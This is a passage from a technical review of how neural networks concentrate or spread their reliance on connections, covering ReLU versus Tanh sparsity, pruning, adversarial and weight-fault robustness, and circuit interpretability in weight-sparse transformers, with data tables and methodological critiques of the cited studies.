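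High sparsity in one layer also doesn't mean that the whole model is sparse. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) discusses models with more than 90% sparsity in parts of their feed-forward layers, and notes that this sparsity is localised.

None of these experiments included Tanh, and their results probably do not extend to it. SiLU approaches zero for strongly negative sums, but Tanh approaches −1, so a Tanh network can have many activations near zero only if many of the sums are also near zero.

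### What the neurons learn

The activation function also influences whether neurons in a layer learn different roles or similar ones. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained 20 networks with each activation function. Each network had one hidden layer and learned to sort points from four random clusters into two labels, with two clusters per label. They measured what information about the input the hidden layer preserved.

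Both kinds of network learned the labels, but the Tanh layers came to reflect mostly the labels, while the ReLU layers kept more of the clusters' arrangement. A simple classifier using the hidden layer could also sort the clusters into pairs the network had not been trained to distinguish. This sorting became easier during training with ReLU and harder with Tanh.

The slope in the gradient formula explains the difference. Take a neuron that supports the first label, and suppose its sum is 2 for one cluster with that label and −0.5 for the other. The slopes are then:

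| | Cluster with sum 2 | Cluster with sum −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.07 | 0.79 |

A ReLU neuron learns only from the cluster it already responds to, so it specialises further. If the errors are equal, a Tanh neuron learns about 11 times as much from the other cluster, so its responses to the two clusters become more alike.

To test this explanation, Alleman and colleagues used a ReLU capped at 1, which is flat on both sides. Networks with this function behaved almost identically to Tanh networks. The general pattern also appeared in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, and in two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of photographs, though the size of the effect varied. But the pattern did not always hold. A single Tanh layer could not reflect the labels when no straight boundary could separate them even partly, and enough noise in the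 training inputs made Tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

If many Tanh neurons learn nearly the same distinction, removing any one of them should have little effect, because the others still make that distinction. Specialised ReLU neurons should be harder to replace, but each should matter for fewer inputs. Over a whole dataset, both networks could therefore rely on many neurons, the Tanh network because its neurons are near-duplicates and the ReLU network because different neurons matter for different inputs. Alleman and colleagues did not delete neurons or connections, so this remains a prediction.

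### Pruning networks with each function

Evci pruned whole units in both ReLU and Tanh networks, and Tan and colleagues pruned individual weights in both. Their aim was to compare pruning scores rather than activation functions. The other experiments used networks that were sparse during training, so they show how well sparse networks learn rather than which connections a trained network relies on.

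Dubowski (2020), in *Activation function impact on Sparse Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with hidden layers of 4,000, 1,000 and 4,000 neurons. The training method starts with a sparse network, then repeatedly removes the weights closest to zero and adds new ones at random places. Accuracy (%) after 500 passes through the data was:

| Connections missing | ReLU | Tanh |
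|---|---|---|
| none | 63.2 | 49.7 |
| 71.2% | 69.2 | 64.4 |
| 88.5% | 71.6 | 63.9 |
| 94.25% | 70.6 | 62.2 |
| 97.12% | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| 98.85% | 64.9 | 57.3 |

ReLU did best with 88.5% of the connections missing and Tanh with 71.2%, and Dubowski concludes that the best level of sparsity depends on the activation function. However, the two networks lost accuracy at similar rates when more connections were removed beyond those levels. With 98.85% missing, the ReLU network kept 89% of its best advantage over random guessing, and the Tanh network kept 87%. All the networks used the same learning rate, which may explain why the full Tanh network did so badly. The table gives stronger evidence for Tanh being harder to train in this set-up than for it needing more connections.

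A bad pruning score can make the difference look much larger. *Robust Pruning at Initialization* (2020) removed connections from residual networks before training them on CIFAR-10, using either the gradient score SNIP or a method that adds a rescaling step. The table gives accuracy (%) for one of these networks at four increasing levels of sparsity.

| Sparsity level | ReLU, SNIP | Tanh, SNIP | ReLU, with rescaling | Tanh, with rescaling |
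|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 10.0 | 89.6 | 88.2 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 58.8 | 58.2 |

With SNIP, the Tanh network fell to random guessing at the second level, where the ReLU network still reached 89.2%. With rescaling, the two networks were never more than 2.6 points apart. The Tanh network therefore failed because of which connections were kept, not because Tanh networks cannot work with few connections. Sparse Tanh networks are also possible in theory. Earlier proofs for ReLU show that a sufficiently wide random network contains a sparse part that performs well without training, and *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth* (2022) extends these proofs to many other activation functions.

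### Tanh in adversarial training

Comparisons of ReLU and Tanh under adversarial training are now several years old, and they measure accuracy rather than the importance of connections. Kurakin and colleagues trained an image classifier called Inception v3 on ImageNet in 2016, using one-step attacks. They then tested it with one-step attacks and two iterative ones. The targeted attack pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely, and the untargeted one pushes it away from the correct class. Some of the accuracies (%) were:

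| Test | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| One-step attack, ε = 2 | 74.6 | 63.7 |
| One-step attack, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 61.9 |
| Targeted iterative attack, ε = 2 | 30.2 | 35.8 |
| Targeted iterative attack, ε = 4 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Untargeted iterative attack, ε = 2 | 28.4 | 24.5 |

Kurakin and colleagues suggest other activation functions as an additional defence against iterative attacks, but Tanh beat ReLU in only one of the eight iterative tests. A ReLU capped at 6 beat ordinary ReLU in all eight. Saturation on both sides may help a little. But it also shrinks the gradients these attacks use, so part of the gain could come from a less effective attack.

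Tanh also did worse in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using PGD with ε = 8/255. The ReLU network reached 82.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.6% under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 80.1% and 49.1% for the Tanh network. But the Tanh network's weight decay was 0.00005, a tenth of the ReLU network's, because Tanh did much worse with the stronger setting. They also found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is larger than the 4.5-point gap between ReLU and Tanh. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of Tanh from that of weaker decay.

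*Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2020) argues for using Tanh, but only just before the final classification layer. With ReLU, a network can lower its loss by enlarging the values it sends to that layer, without making the classes harder to confuse. Tanh limits those values, so the network has to separate the classes instead. Tanh combined with a penalty that pushes the weights for different classes apart reportedly gave 94.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.4% under 20 steps of PGD.

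The second figure is hard to believe. Two years later, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) reported 61.1% as the best result until then without extra data, in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They used AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, but in their tests it lowered accuracy by only about four points more than PGD did. PGD relies on gradients, which are very small when Tanh neurons saturate, so the attack may have failed. Xu and colleagues also tried other attacks, but an independent test with attacks that need no gradients would be more convincing.

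Huang and colleagues compared ReLU with three smooth functions (SiLU, GELU and Softplus) but did not test Tanh. They first chose the best of three weight-decay strengths for each function, and the best strength differed between functions. With basic adversarial training, ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most cases. SiLU gave a meaningful improvement only with a longer and more elaborate training method.

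The smooth functions also worked well only when weight decay did not act on the learned scales and shifts of batch normalisation, probably because shrinking these values changes what a smooth neuron computes. If a ReLU neuron's sums shrink, the next layer can compensate, but a Tanh neuron whose sums shrink from 2 to 0.2 becomes almost linear. This may also be why Tanh needed weaker decay in the experiment by Pang and colleagues. Comparing ReLU and Tanh networks trained with the same weight decay may therefore be unfair, because a difference in how they rely on their connections could come from the decay as much as from the activation function.

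## Whether concentrated reliance makes a network fragile

Researchers have proposed two conflicting hypotheses about which connections make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature*, Tan, Sia and colleagues (2024) argue that heavily used bottlenecks are a likely weakness and that training should balance the load across all connections. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, instead attribute the vulnerability to connections that training did little to strengthen. They suggest that ordinary inputs travel along a few well-trained connections while adversarial inputs exploit the rest, so removing the rest might make the network more robust.

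Both hypotheses concern altered inputs. Damage to the weights is a different threat, and a network that withstands one may fail under the other.

### Bottlenecks as the weak point

The 2024 study comes from the group that later developed neural curvature for pruning, and it uses a simpler definition. A connection with weight w again has a cost of 1/|w|, and the method applies ordinary Ollivier-Ricci curvature to the resulting graph. It first adapts the graph to each image:

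1. Remove every connection that leaves an inactive ReLU neuron.
2. For each active neuron, discard the incoming connections with negative weights, and scale down the positive weights so that the neuron's sum stays the same.

Suppose a neuron receives the value 1 through three connections with weights of 3, 1 and −2. Its sum is 2, but the positive connections alone contribute 4. The method therefore halves the positive weights to 1.5 and 0.5, and their reciprocals, 0.67 and 2, become the connections' lengths in the graph. It ignores the negative connection, although deleting that connection from the real network would double the neuron's output. The published algorithm is also ambiguous about negative connections. Taken literally, it gives them a length of 0, which would make them the shortest routes in the graph, but the accompanying text suggests a weight of 0 instead.

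Tan and colleagues trained small fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, with either two hidden layers (15 and 20 neurons) or four (15, 25, 20 and 15). They trained each design plainly, with weight decay and adversarially, but the paper does not give the strength of the decay or the perturbation limit used in training. They also trained one convolutional network plainly. These are the shares of test images that each network classified correctly under PGD:

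| Network and training | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.07 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [15,20], plain | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| [15,20], weight decay | 0.851 | 0.421 | 0.175 | 0.014 |
| [15,20], adversarial | 0.845 | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.270 |
| [15,25,20,15], plain | 0.471 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| [15,25,20,15], weight decay | 0.801 | 0.311 | 0.109 | 0.001 |
| [15,25,20,15], adversarial | 0.862 | 0.780 | 0.692 | 0.253 |
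| Convolutional, plain | 0.939 | 0.725 | 0.409 | 0.017 |

For each network and each ε, the researchers then selected images that the network classified robustly and computed the curvature of its connections on those images. They plotted the results as a cumulative curve, which gives the share of connections at or below each curvature. When more curvatures are strongly negative, the curve rises earlier and the area under it is larger. The paper therefore reads a larger area as more bottlenecks. The average areas were:

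| Network and training | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.07 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [15,20], plain | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – |
| [15,20], weight decay | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| [15,20], adversarial | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| [15,25,20,15], plain | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.08 | – |
| [15,25,20,15], weight decay | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.24 | – |
| [15,25,20,15], adversarial | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
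| Convolutional, plain | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.73 | 3.66 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that both more robust images and more robust networks have fewer bottlenecks. The areas give some support to the claim about images. In both plainly trained fully connected networks, the area falls by about 12% between ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.1. But it is nearly flat in the adversarially trained networks and rises slightly in the convolutional one. Tan and colleagues suggest that the trend is weaker in the convolutional network because each of its neurons has few connections.

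Some of the declines also rest on very few images. The plain [15,20] network classified only 0.5% of the 10,000 test images robustly at ε = 0.1, about five per digit. The plan was to average over 70 per digit.

The areas contradict the claim about networks. For both fully connected designs, the adversarially trained network is the most robust at every limit from 0.07 upwards, yet it has the largest area. At ε = 0.03, its area is about 25% larger than the plainly trained network's. This difference is twice the size of the decline within the plain networks and in the opposite direction. According to a note in the paper, some areas changed after a small correction to the code, so the conclusion may have fitted the earlier numbers better.

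### Comparing areas between networks

Although the adversarially trained networks have larger areas, they don't necessarily have more bottlenecks. If the cumulative curve runs up to a value c that no curvature exceeds, the area under it is

area = c − average curvature

The highest possible curvature is 1. If c = 1, an area of 1.03 means an average curvature of −0.03, and an area of 1.28 means −0.28. The paper does not state the range it used, but for any range the area depends on how negative the curvatures are as well as on how many are negative. Suppose one network has nine connections with a curvature of 1 and one with −9, while another has five with 1 and five with −1. With c = 1, both networks have an area of 1 because their average curvature is 0, although the first has one bottleneck and the second has five.

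Curvature also depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights in each layer of a ReLU network. Adversarial training may alter that scale, and it may also change how many neurons are active on a typical image. Rescaling each hidden neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, then comparing the networks on the same images, would remove some of these differences.

Comparisons between images within one network are safer because the weights stay the same, but they show only a correlation. An image that closely resembles its class may be hard to attack and may also activate the network in a way that produces less negative curvatures, without the curvatures affecting robustness.

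The reasoning from graphs to inputs also has a gap, because a bottleneck makes a graph fragile to the removal of that edge, whereas an adversarial attack leaves every edge in place and changes the input. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat the link between bottlenecks and adversarial fragility as a hypothesis. The toy networks with one strong connection or ten weak ones illustrate that balancing the load can help against altered inputs only if it also changes the function the network computes.

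The paper proposes doing this with a training penalty on low-curvature connections, but does not test it. Tan and colleagues cite the paper as an inspiration for their 2026 pruning study, but they define curvature differently and measure only ordinary accuracy.

### Under-optimised connections as the weak point

Goibert and colleagues observe that one can often prune most of a network without losing accuracy. They infer that ordinary inputs depend on a small set of "highway" connections, and that the others, which they call under-optimised, carry little useful information but can still carry an attack.

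For each input, they draw a graph in which the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight times the activation it receives. They keep only the connections whose weights grew least in size during training, as measured by

magnitude increase = |final weight| − |starting weight|

The researchers kept the same connections for every input, so any differences between the graphs came from the activations. They kept 2.5% of the connections in a small MNIST network and 30% in selected layers of a CIFAR-10 network.

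This rule does not quite select the connections that training left alone:

| Starting weight | Final weight | Magnitude increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The weight that never moved has the same score as the one that changed sign, and the weight that training shrank has the lowest score. When researchers keep only the lowest-scoring 2.5%, they probably select mostly weights that started large and became small. These weights may well be unimportant, but training did change them.

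The researchers compared the graphs using persistence diagrams, which describe how a graph's neurons group into clusters at different connection strengths. The calculation starts with unconnected neurons and adds the connections from strongest to weakest. A cluster is born when its first connection is added, and dies when a later connection joins it to an older cluster. Suppose neurons a and b have a connection of strength 5, c and d one of strength 3, and b and c one of strength 1. The first cluster is born at 5 and never dies. The second is born at 3 and dies at 1, when the connection between b and c joins it to the first. Each cluster becomes one point in the diagram, whose coordinates are the strengths at which the cluster is born and dies.

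Goibert and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to produce more scattered graphs, with more clusters. In the small MNIST network, the number of points in the diagram was enough to tell ordinary and adversarial inputs apart. For larger networks, they trained a detector only on the diagrams of ordinary images, so that it would flag anything unusual. They tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10, against PGD and two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. It outperformed two established detectors except on CIFAR-10, where the results were similar.

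One test used a residual network trained on SVHN and a PGD attack with ε = 0.01. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector based on diagrams scored 0.873, compared with 0.776 and 0.712 for the other two. Results were weaker on CIFAR-100, where the diagrams were almost useless for detecting the two attacks other than PGD.

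### From detection to cause

These results are good evidence that adversarial inputs have a detectable effect on the selected connections, but much weaker evidence that attacks depend on those connections to succeed. An altered image changes activations throughout the network, and some of these changes may appear in connections that don't contribute to the wrong answer.

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, had earlier found such a trace without selecting under-optimised connections. They used diagrams of the whole graph and detected adversarial MNIST images with 98% accuracy. In one of their examples, a digit and its adversarial version have similar diagrams even though the network assigns them different labels. An image altered from another digit has a less similar diagram, even though the network gives it the same label as the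 original digit. In that example, at least, the adversarial image still follows much of the original image's route through the network.

Goibert and colleagues compared under-optimised and well-optimised connections directly on CIFAR-10, and detected adversarial examples better with the under-optimised ones. Their detector performed almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on standard ones, which they take as a sign that all kinds of adversarial example use under-optimised connections. But adversarial training makes attacks succeed less often, so if adversarial examples use these connections to the same extent in both kinds of network, that use cannot by itself explain how vulnerable a network is.

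Removing the connections would be a more direct test. The researchers pruned an MNIST network, attacked it with PGD, and report that removing about 67% of the connections seemed to help it resist the attack. Their procedure resets the surviving weights to their starting values and retrains them, so the improvement could come from the retraining. They also tested only one small network, and findings on pruning and robustness conflict.

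Their theoretical argument is that fewer routes through the network should make the output less sensitive. In a ReLU network, the rate at which an output changes with an input value is

slope = sum, over all active paths from that input to that output, of the product of the weights along the path

Removing paths can lower the slope by leaving fewer terms in the sum, but it can also raise the slope if the removed terms were cancelling others. If one path contributes 5 and another −4, the slope is 1, and pruning the weaker path raises it to 5. Removing connections could therefore make a network more sensitive, and which effect is larger has to be measured.

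### Weights that the data never train

A better-understood mechanism gives partial support to the hypothesis about under-optimised connections. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, study inputs that vary in some directions but not in others. Take a linear model with two inputs, one of which is always 0 in the training data:

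f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with x₂ = 0

The gradient for w₂ is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. That value has no effect on the training examples, but it affects the output if an attacker changes x₂. If there are 100 such inputs with leftover weights of size 0.05, changing each input by 0.1 in the worst direction shifts the output by 0.5.

Adding noise to the unused inputs makes gradient descent shrink these weights, but the noise has to be large or the data plentiful. In the linear example, the number of training examples needed to keep w₂ small grows as 1/σ², where σ is the size of the noise, so halving the noise requires four times as many examples.

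*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. Standard training leaves large gradients at right angles to the data, so small changes in those directions can make the network give the wrong output. Starting with smaller weights or adding an L2 penalty makes the network more robust to these changes.

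Weight decay should help for the same reason, because it shrinks any weight that the training examples do not support. Consistent with this, weight decay raised the robust accuracy of the [15,20] network from 0.044 to 0.421 at ε = 0.07 in Tan and colleagues' MNIST experiments. Many pixels near the edge of MNIST images are almost always black, so there should be many unsupported weights to shrink. However, nobody has shown that this explains the improvement, and weight decay also changes the weights that the network does use.

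The mechanism is narrower than the hypothesis of Goibert and colleagues. It concerns directions in which the training data do not vary, whereas under-optimised connections can occur anywhere in a network and may carry values that vary widely. The selection rule also ranks a weight that training left unchanged, whose magnitude increase is 0, behind every weight that shrank.

### Weight decay as a defence

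Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argue that weight decay is the sounder of the two defences. For a linear classifier, the margin equals

y(w · x + b) = ‖w‖₂ · d

where d is the distance from x to the boundary between the classes, counted as positive on the correct side. An attack of Euclidean length ε turns this into ‖w‖₂(d − ε). Adversarial training therefore shifts every example towards the wrong side by ε, while weight decay changes the scale ‖w‖₂.

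The scale of the weights determines which examples influence the boundary. Suppose the loss is logistic and two examples lie at distances of 0.2 and 2 from the boundary. If ‖w‖₂ is 5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is about 6,000 times as large for the near example as for the far one. If ‖w‖₂ is 0.5, it is only 1.8 times as large. Strong weight decay keeps ‖w‖₂ small, so the boundary reflects the classes as a whole and not just the few examples closest to it. Shifting can make training unstable if ε exceeds the distance of most examples, because those examples end up on the wrong side of the boundary.

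Galloway and colleagues tested these ideas on a linear classifier that distinguishes the digits 3 and 7. They used a one-step attack, which is the strongest possible one against a linear classifier when each pixel may change by at most ε. The first row gives an earlier published baseline, and the attack used ε = 0.25:

| Training | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.6% | 99% |
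| L2 penalty, starting from the difference between the average digits | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial | about 4% | about 29% |

The L1 penalty helps more than the L2 penalty, as expected when the attack reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training helps most, but it leaves all but a few weights close to zero. An attacker could reduce this classifier's accuracy to chance by setting a few of the most heavily weighted pixels. The plain classifier resisted that attack, and the one with an L2 penalty resisted both attacks reasonably well.

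This is the clearest example of concentration causing vulnerability to altered inputs. The model is a linear classifier with exactly one connection per pixel, so relying on few pixels is the same as relying on few connections. Concentration protects the classifier against attacks that can change every pixel a little, but exposes it to attacks that can change a few pixels a lot.

On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 250 times as many parameters. According to the description of the training, the small network used both adversarial training and weight decay, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two methods. The large network was more accurate under PGD until ε reached about 40, far beyond the usual limit of 8. The small network was more accurate when the attacker randomly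 swapped pixel values. With 26% of the values swapped, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the large one.

A fairer test of weight decay compares the small network with an otherwise identical one trained without decay. For ε below 16, decay usually raised accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 points. Above 16, the network without decay did slightly better, though accuracy had already fallen to about 15% for both. Some first-layer filters in the network with decay had become exactly zero, which suggests that a network can rely on fewer filters and also be modestly more robust. The comparison cannot show whether one caused the other.

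Several other studies associate stronger decay with robustness:

- In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), stronger weight decay lowered the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. It also raised certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the limit.
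- *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) counts how finely a ReLU network divides up the space around its data. This complexity drops late in training, while robustness to adversarial examples improves. The drop seems to come earlier with stronger weight decay.
- Ghiasi et al. (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjust the strength of decay during adversarial training. They report robust accuracy 20% higher in relative terms on CIFAR-100, and 10% higher on CIFAR-10, than with the best fixed strength.

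Weight decay appears to be a weaker defence than adversarial training against the attack that adversarial training targets, but useful when combined with it. In Tan and colleagues' MNIST results, the [15,20] network had a robust accuracy of 0.175 at ε = 0.1 with weight decay alone, compared with 0.685 with adversarial training. None of these studies measured how the networks distributed their reliance over connections, so they cannot show that concentration explains the benefit.

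### Experiments that could decide between the hypotheses

Researchers could train a network, save its starting weights, and mark two groups of connections of equal size. One group would contain the connections with the most negative curvature on ordinary images, and the other those whose weights grew least. Changing one group at a time and measuring robust accuracy would separate the hypotheses:

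| Experiment | If bottlenecks cause vulnerability | If under-optimised connections cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the under-optimised connections without retraining | Robust accuracy stays the same or falls | Robust accuracy rises |
| Retrain only the bottlenecks, using adversarial training | Large gain | Small gain |
| Retrain only the under-optimised connections, using adversarial training | Small gain | Large gain |
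| Train a new network with a penalty on bottlenecks | Robust accuracy rises | No clear change |

Each experiment needs a control that applies the same treatment to a random group of the same size. The retraining experiments need particular care because a group could gain robustness simply by learning something new. The penalty on bottlenecks also needs a comparison with ordinary weight decay, which might have the same effect.

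The attacks have to be strong and generated separately for each changed network. Using both PGD, with many steps and random restarts, and gradient-free attacks would make a false gain in robustness less likely.

An easier first test could use existing networks. Sehwag and colleagues made a standard network much more robust just by deleting a well-chosen half of its connections. If the deleted connections were mostly under-optimised, that would support the hypothesis of Goibert and colleagues, but if they included as many of the connections that training had strengthened most, that would count against it.

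### Damage to the weights

Weights can change after training because of faulty memory, rounding or deliberate tampering. Suppose two connections each contribute 1 to a neuron's sum, but with different weights:

| | Weight 0.1, incoming value 10 | Weight 10, incoming value 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the sum if the incoming value changes by 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
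| Change in the sum if the weight changes by 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Change in the sum if the connection is deleted | 1 | 1 |

Changing every value coming into a neuron by up to ε shifts the neuron's weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so small weights protect against changes in the incoming values. Changing every weight by up to ε shifts the weighted sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute incoming values, so small incoming values protect against changes in the weights. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derive the general version for whole layers in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. Neither small weights nor small incoming values protect against deletion.

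Adversarial training discourages shifts caused by changes to the inputs but does nothing directly about those caused by changes to the weights. Tsai and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and attacked the inputs and weights together. The adversarially trained network was at least about as vulnerable to weight changes as the standard one. Networks trained with an added penalty on sensitivity to weight changes did better under the combined attack. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) points out that extending adversarial training to the weights is not straightforward, because the attack and the training would both act on the same parameters.

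Weight decay can also make a network less reliable. In some applications, such as computing on encrypted data, engineers replace ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it. *Neural Networks with (Low-Precision) Polynomial Approximations* (2024) reports that weight decay makes networks less able to withstand the resulting errors. This is probably because decay shrinks the values inside the network but not the errors. Halving every weight in a ReLU network without biases halves the values in the first hidden layer and reduces those in the second to a quarter. An error of fixed size is then twice as large relative to the first layer's values and four times as large relative to the second's.

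Deleting a connection is different because it does less harm when the weights are smaller. This may be why Ghiasi et al. report that smaller weights help their networks withstand pruning, while errors of a fixed size become more harmful.

### Random faults in robust networks

In the most recent test, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) deleted connections directly, as reported in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, either in the standard way or with additional adversarial training at ε = 0.3. They then set a growing share of randomly chosen weights to zero, as a chip fault might, without retraining. The adversarially trained networks began to lose ordinary accuracy at lower fault rates than the standard ones, and the gap became clear beyond 20%.

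This supports the view that adversarially trained networks can spare fewer of their connections. However, those networks also had five extra passes through the data. Dangarikar and Merkel offer another explanation, that faults push the decision boundary back towards the data, but they say their results do not prove it.

They also pruned adversarially trained networks by magnitude and retrained them before adding faults. One might expect a pruned network to be more fragile because its remaining weights have to do all the work. Without faults, ordinary accuracy stayed at about 98% at every pruning level. With 40% of the remaining weights set to zero, the accuracies (%) over five runs were:

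| Connections pruned beforehand | Unaltered images | Under PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 60.5 ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 71.1 ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 81.1 ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 79.0 ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 54.8 ± 17.8 |

Pruning did not make the networks consistently more fragile. After the faults, the most heavily pruned network had 12% of its original connections left and the unpruned one had 60%, yet the two were about equally accurate on unaltered images. At an 80% fault rate, all the networks had close to chance accuracy. Moderate pruning appeared to help, but results varied so much between runs that this advantage is uncertain.

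The variation is interesting in itself, because concentrated and spread reliance respond differently to random deletion. If n connections contribute equally to a sum and each has a probability p of failing, the share of the sum that survives is 1 − p on average, with a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.4, this is 0.15 for ten connections but 0.015 for a thousand. The average loss is the same, but when a network relies on a few connections, its loss depends much more on which ones fail. An attacker who can choose the connections would do even more damage to such a network.

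The wide variation in the unpruned networks could therefore mean that they relied heavily on a small group of weights. These may be in the first convolutional layer, which has only 288 weights and which every later layer depends on. Dangarikar and Merkel cite earlier research in which the lower layers of convolutional networks were much more sensitive to random weight changes than the higher ones. But the variation could also come from the different starting weights in each run, or from small differences in damage, because accuracy can drop suddenly once a sum falls below a threshold. Repeating the random faults many times on the same trained network, one layer at a time, would show how much of the variation depends on which weights the faults hit.

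## Whether the change makes a network easier to interpret

If a network relies on fewer connections, an investigator has less to trace, but the remaining connections may be no easier to understand. "Easier to interpret" can mean that a small set of connections accounts for a behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark correctly. It can also mean that each neuron responds to one recognisable thing, or that people draw correct conclusions from a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Training can improve one of these without improving the others.

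### Two features in one neuron

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a quotation mark. Suppose features a and b are each 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and a network has to reproduce both. With two hidden neurons, each feature can have its own. With only one, the network can give a a weight of 1 and b a weight of −1:

h = a − b

output for a = ReLU(h)

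output for b = ReLU(−h)

If only a is present, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only b is present, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. The network fails only when both are present, because h and both outputs are then 0. This way of representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition.

Sharing works well when features are rare. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both occur in 0.25% of inputs and the average squared error is 0.005. If the neuron represented only a, the average squared error would be 0.05.

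The shared version has one hidden neuron with four connections, and the separate version has two hidden neurons with two connections each. All the weights have a size of 1, so each version relies equally on its four connections, and any measure of how concentrated that reliance is gives both versions the same value. But the shared neuron has two meanings, so concentrating the same computation in fewer neurons can make each neuron harder to interpret.

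### Forcing weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI ran the strongest test of whether fewer connections make a network easier to interpret, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code, and after every AdamW step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still computed gradients for every weight, so a weight at zero could return if its next update was large enough. They also limited activations so that about one in four was nonzero.

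Ordinary weight decay shrinks weights without fixing how many stay nonzero. Even where it removes whole neurons, the remaining neurons can keep all their connections.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it:

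1. Attach an on-off switch to every node, where a node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers exchange values.
2. Replace the output of each switched-off node with its average over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to make both the task loss and the circuit small.
4. Count the nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes.

Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary dense model that performed equally well on the training data. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

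Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from how circuit size is measured, because the search removes nodes but counts edges. Ten channels fully connected to ten neurons have 100 edges, but if each neuron keeps only two incoming connections, the same 20 nodes have 20 edges. A dense circuit might shrink considerably if the search could also remove individual edges.

The circuits themselves are better evidence. The quotation-mark circuit has nine edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The four main components have only 41 edges in total, so an investigator could plausibly trace them without knowing the task in advance. A circuit that counts nested brackets also needs only a few edges, but its main channels have 283 edges, and related components that the explanation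 leaves out have another 1,217.

The researchers also used the bracket circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A readable circuit can therefore help people find inputs that cause a network to make mistakes, but it does not make the network robust.

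### The cost of sparse weights

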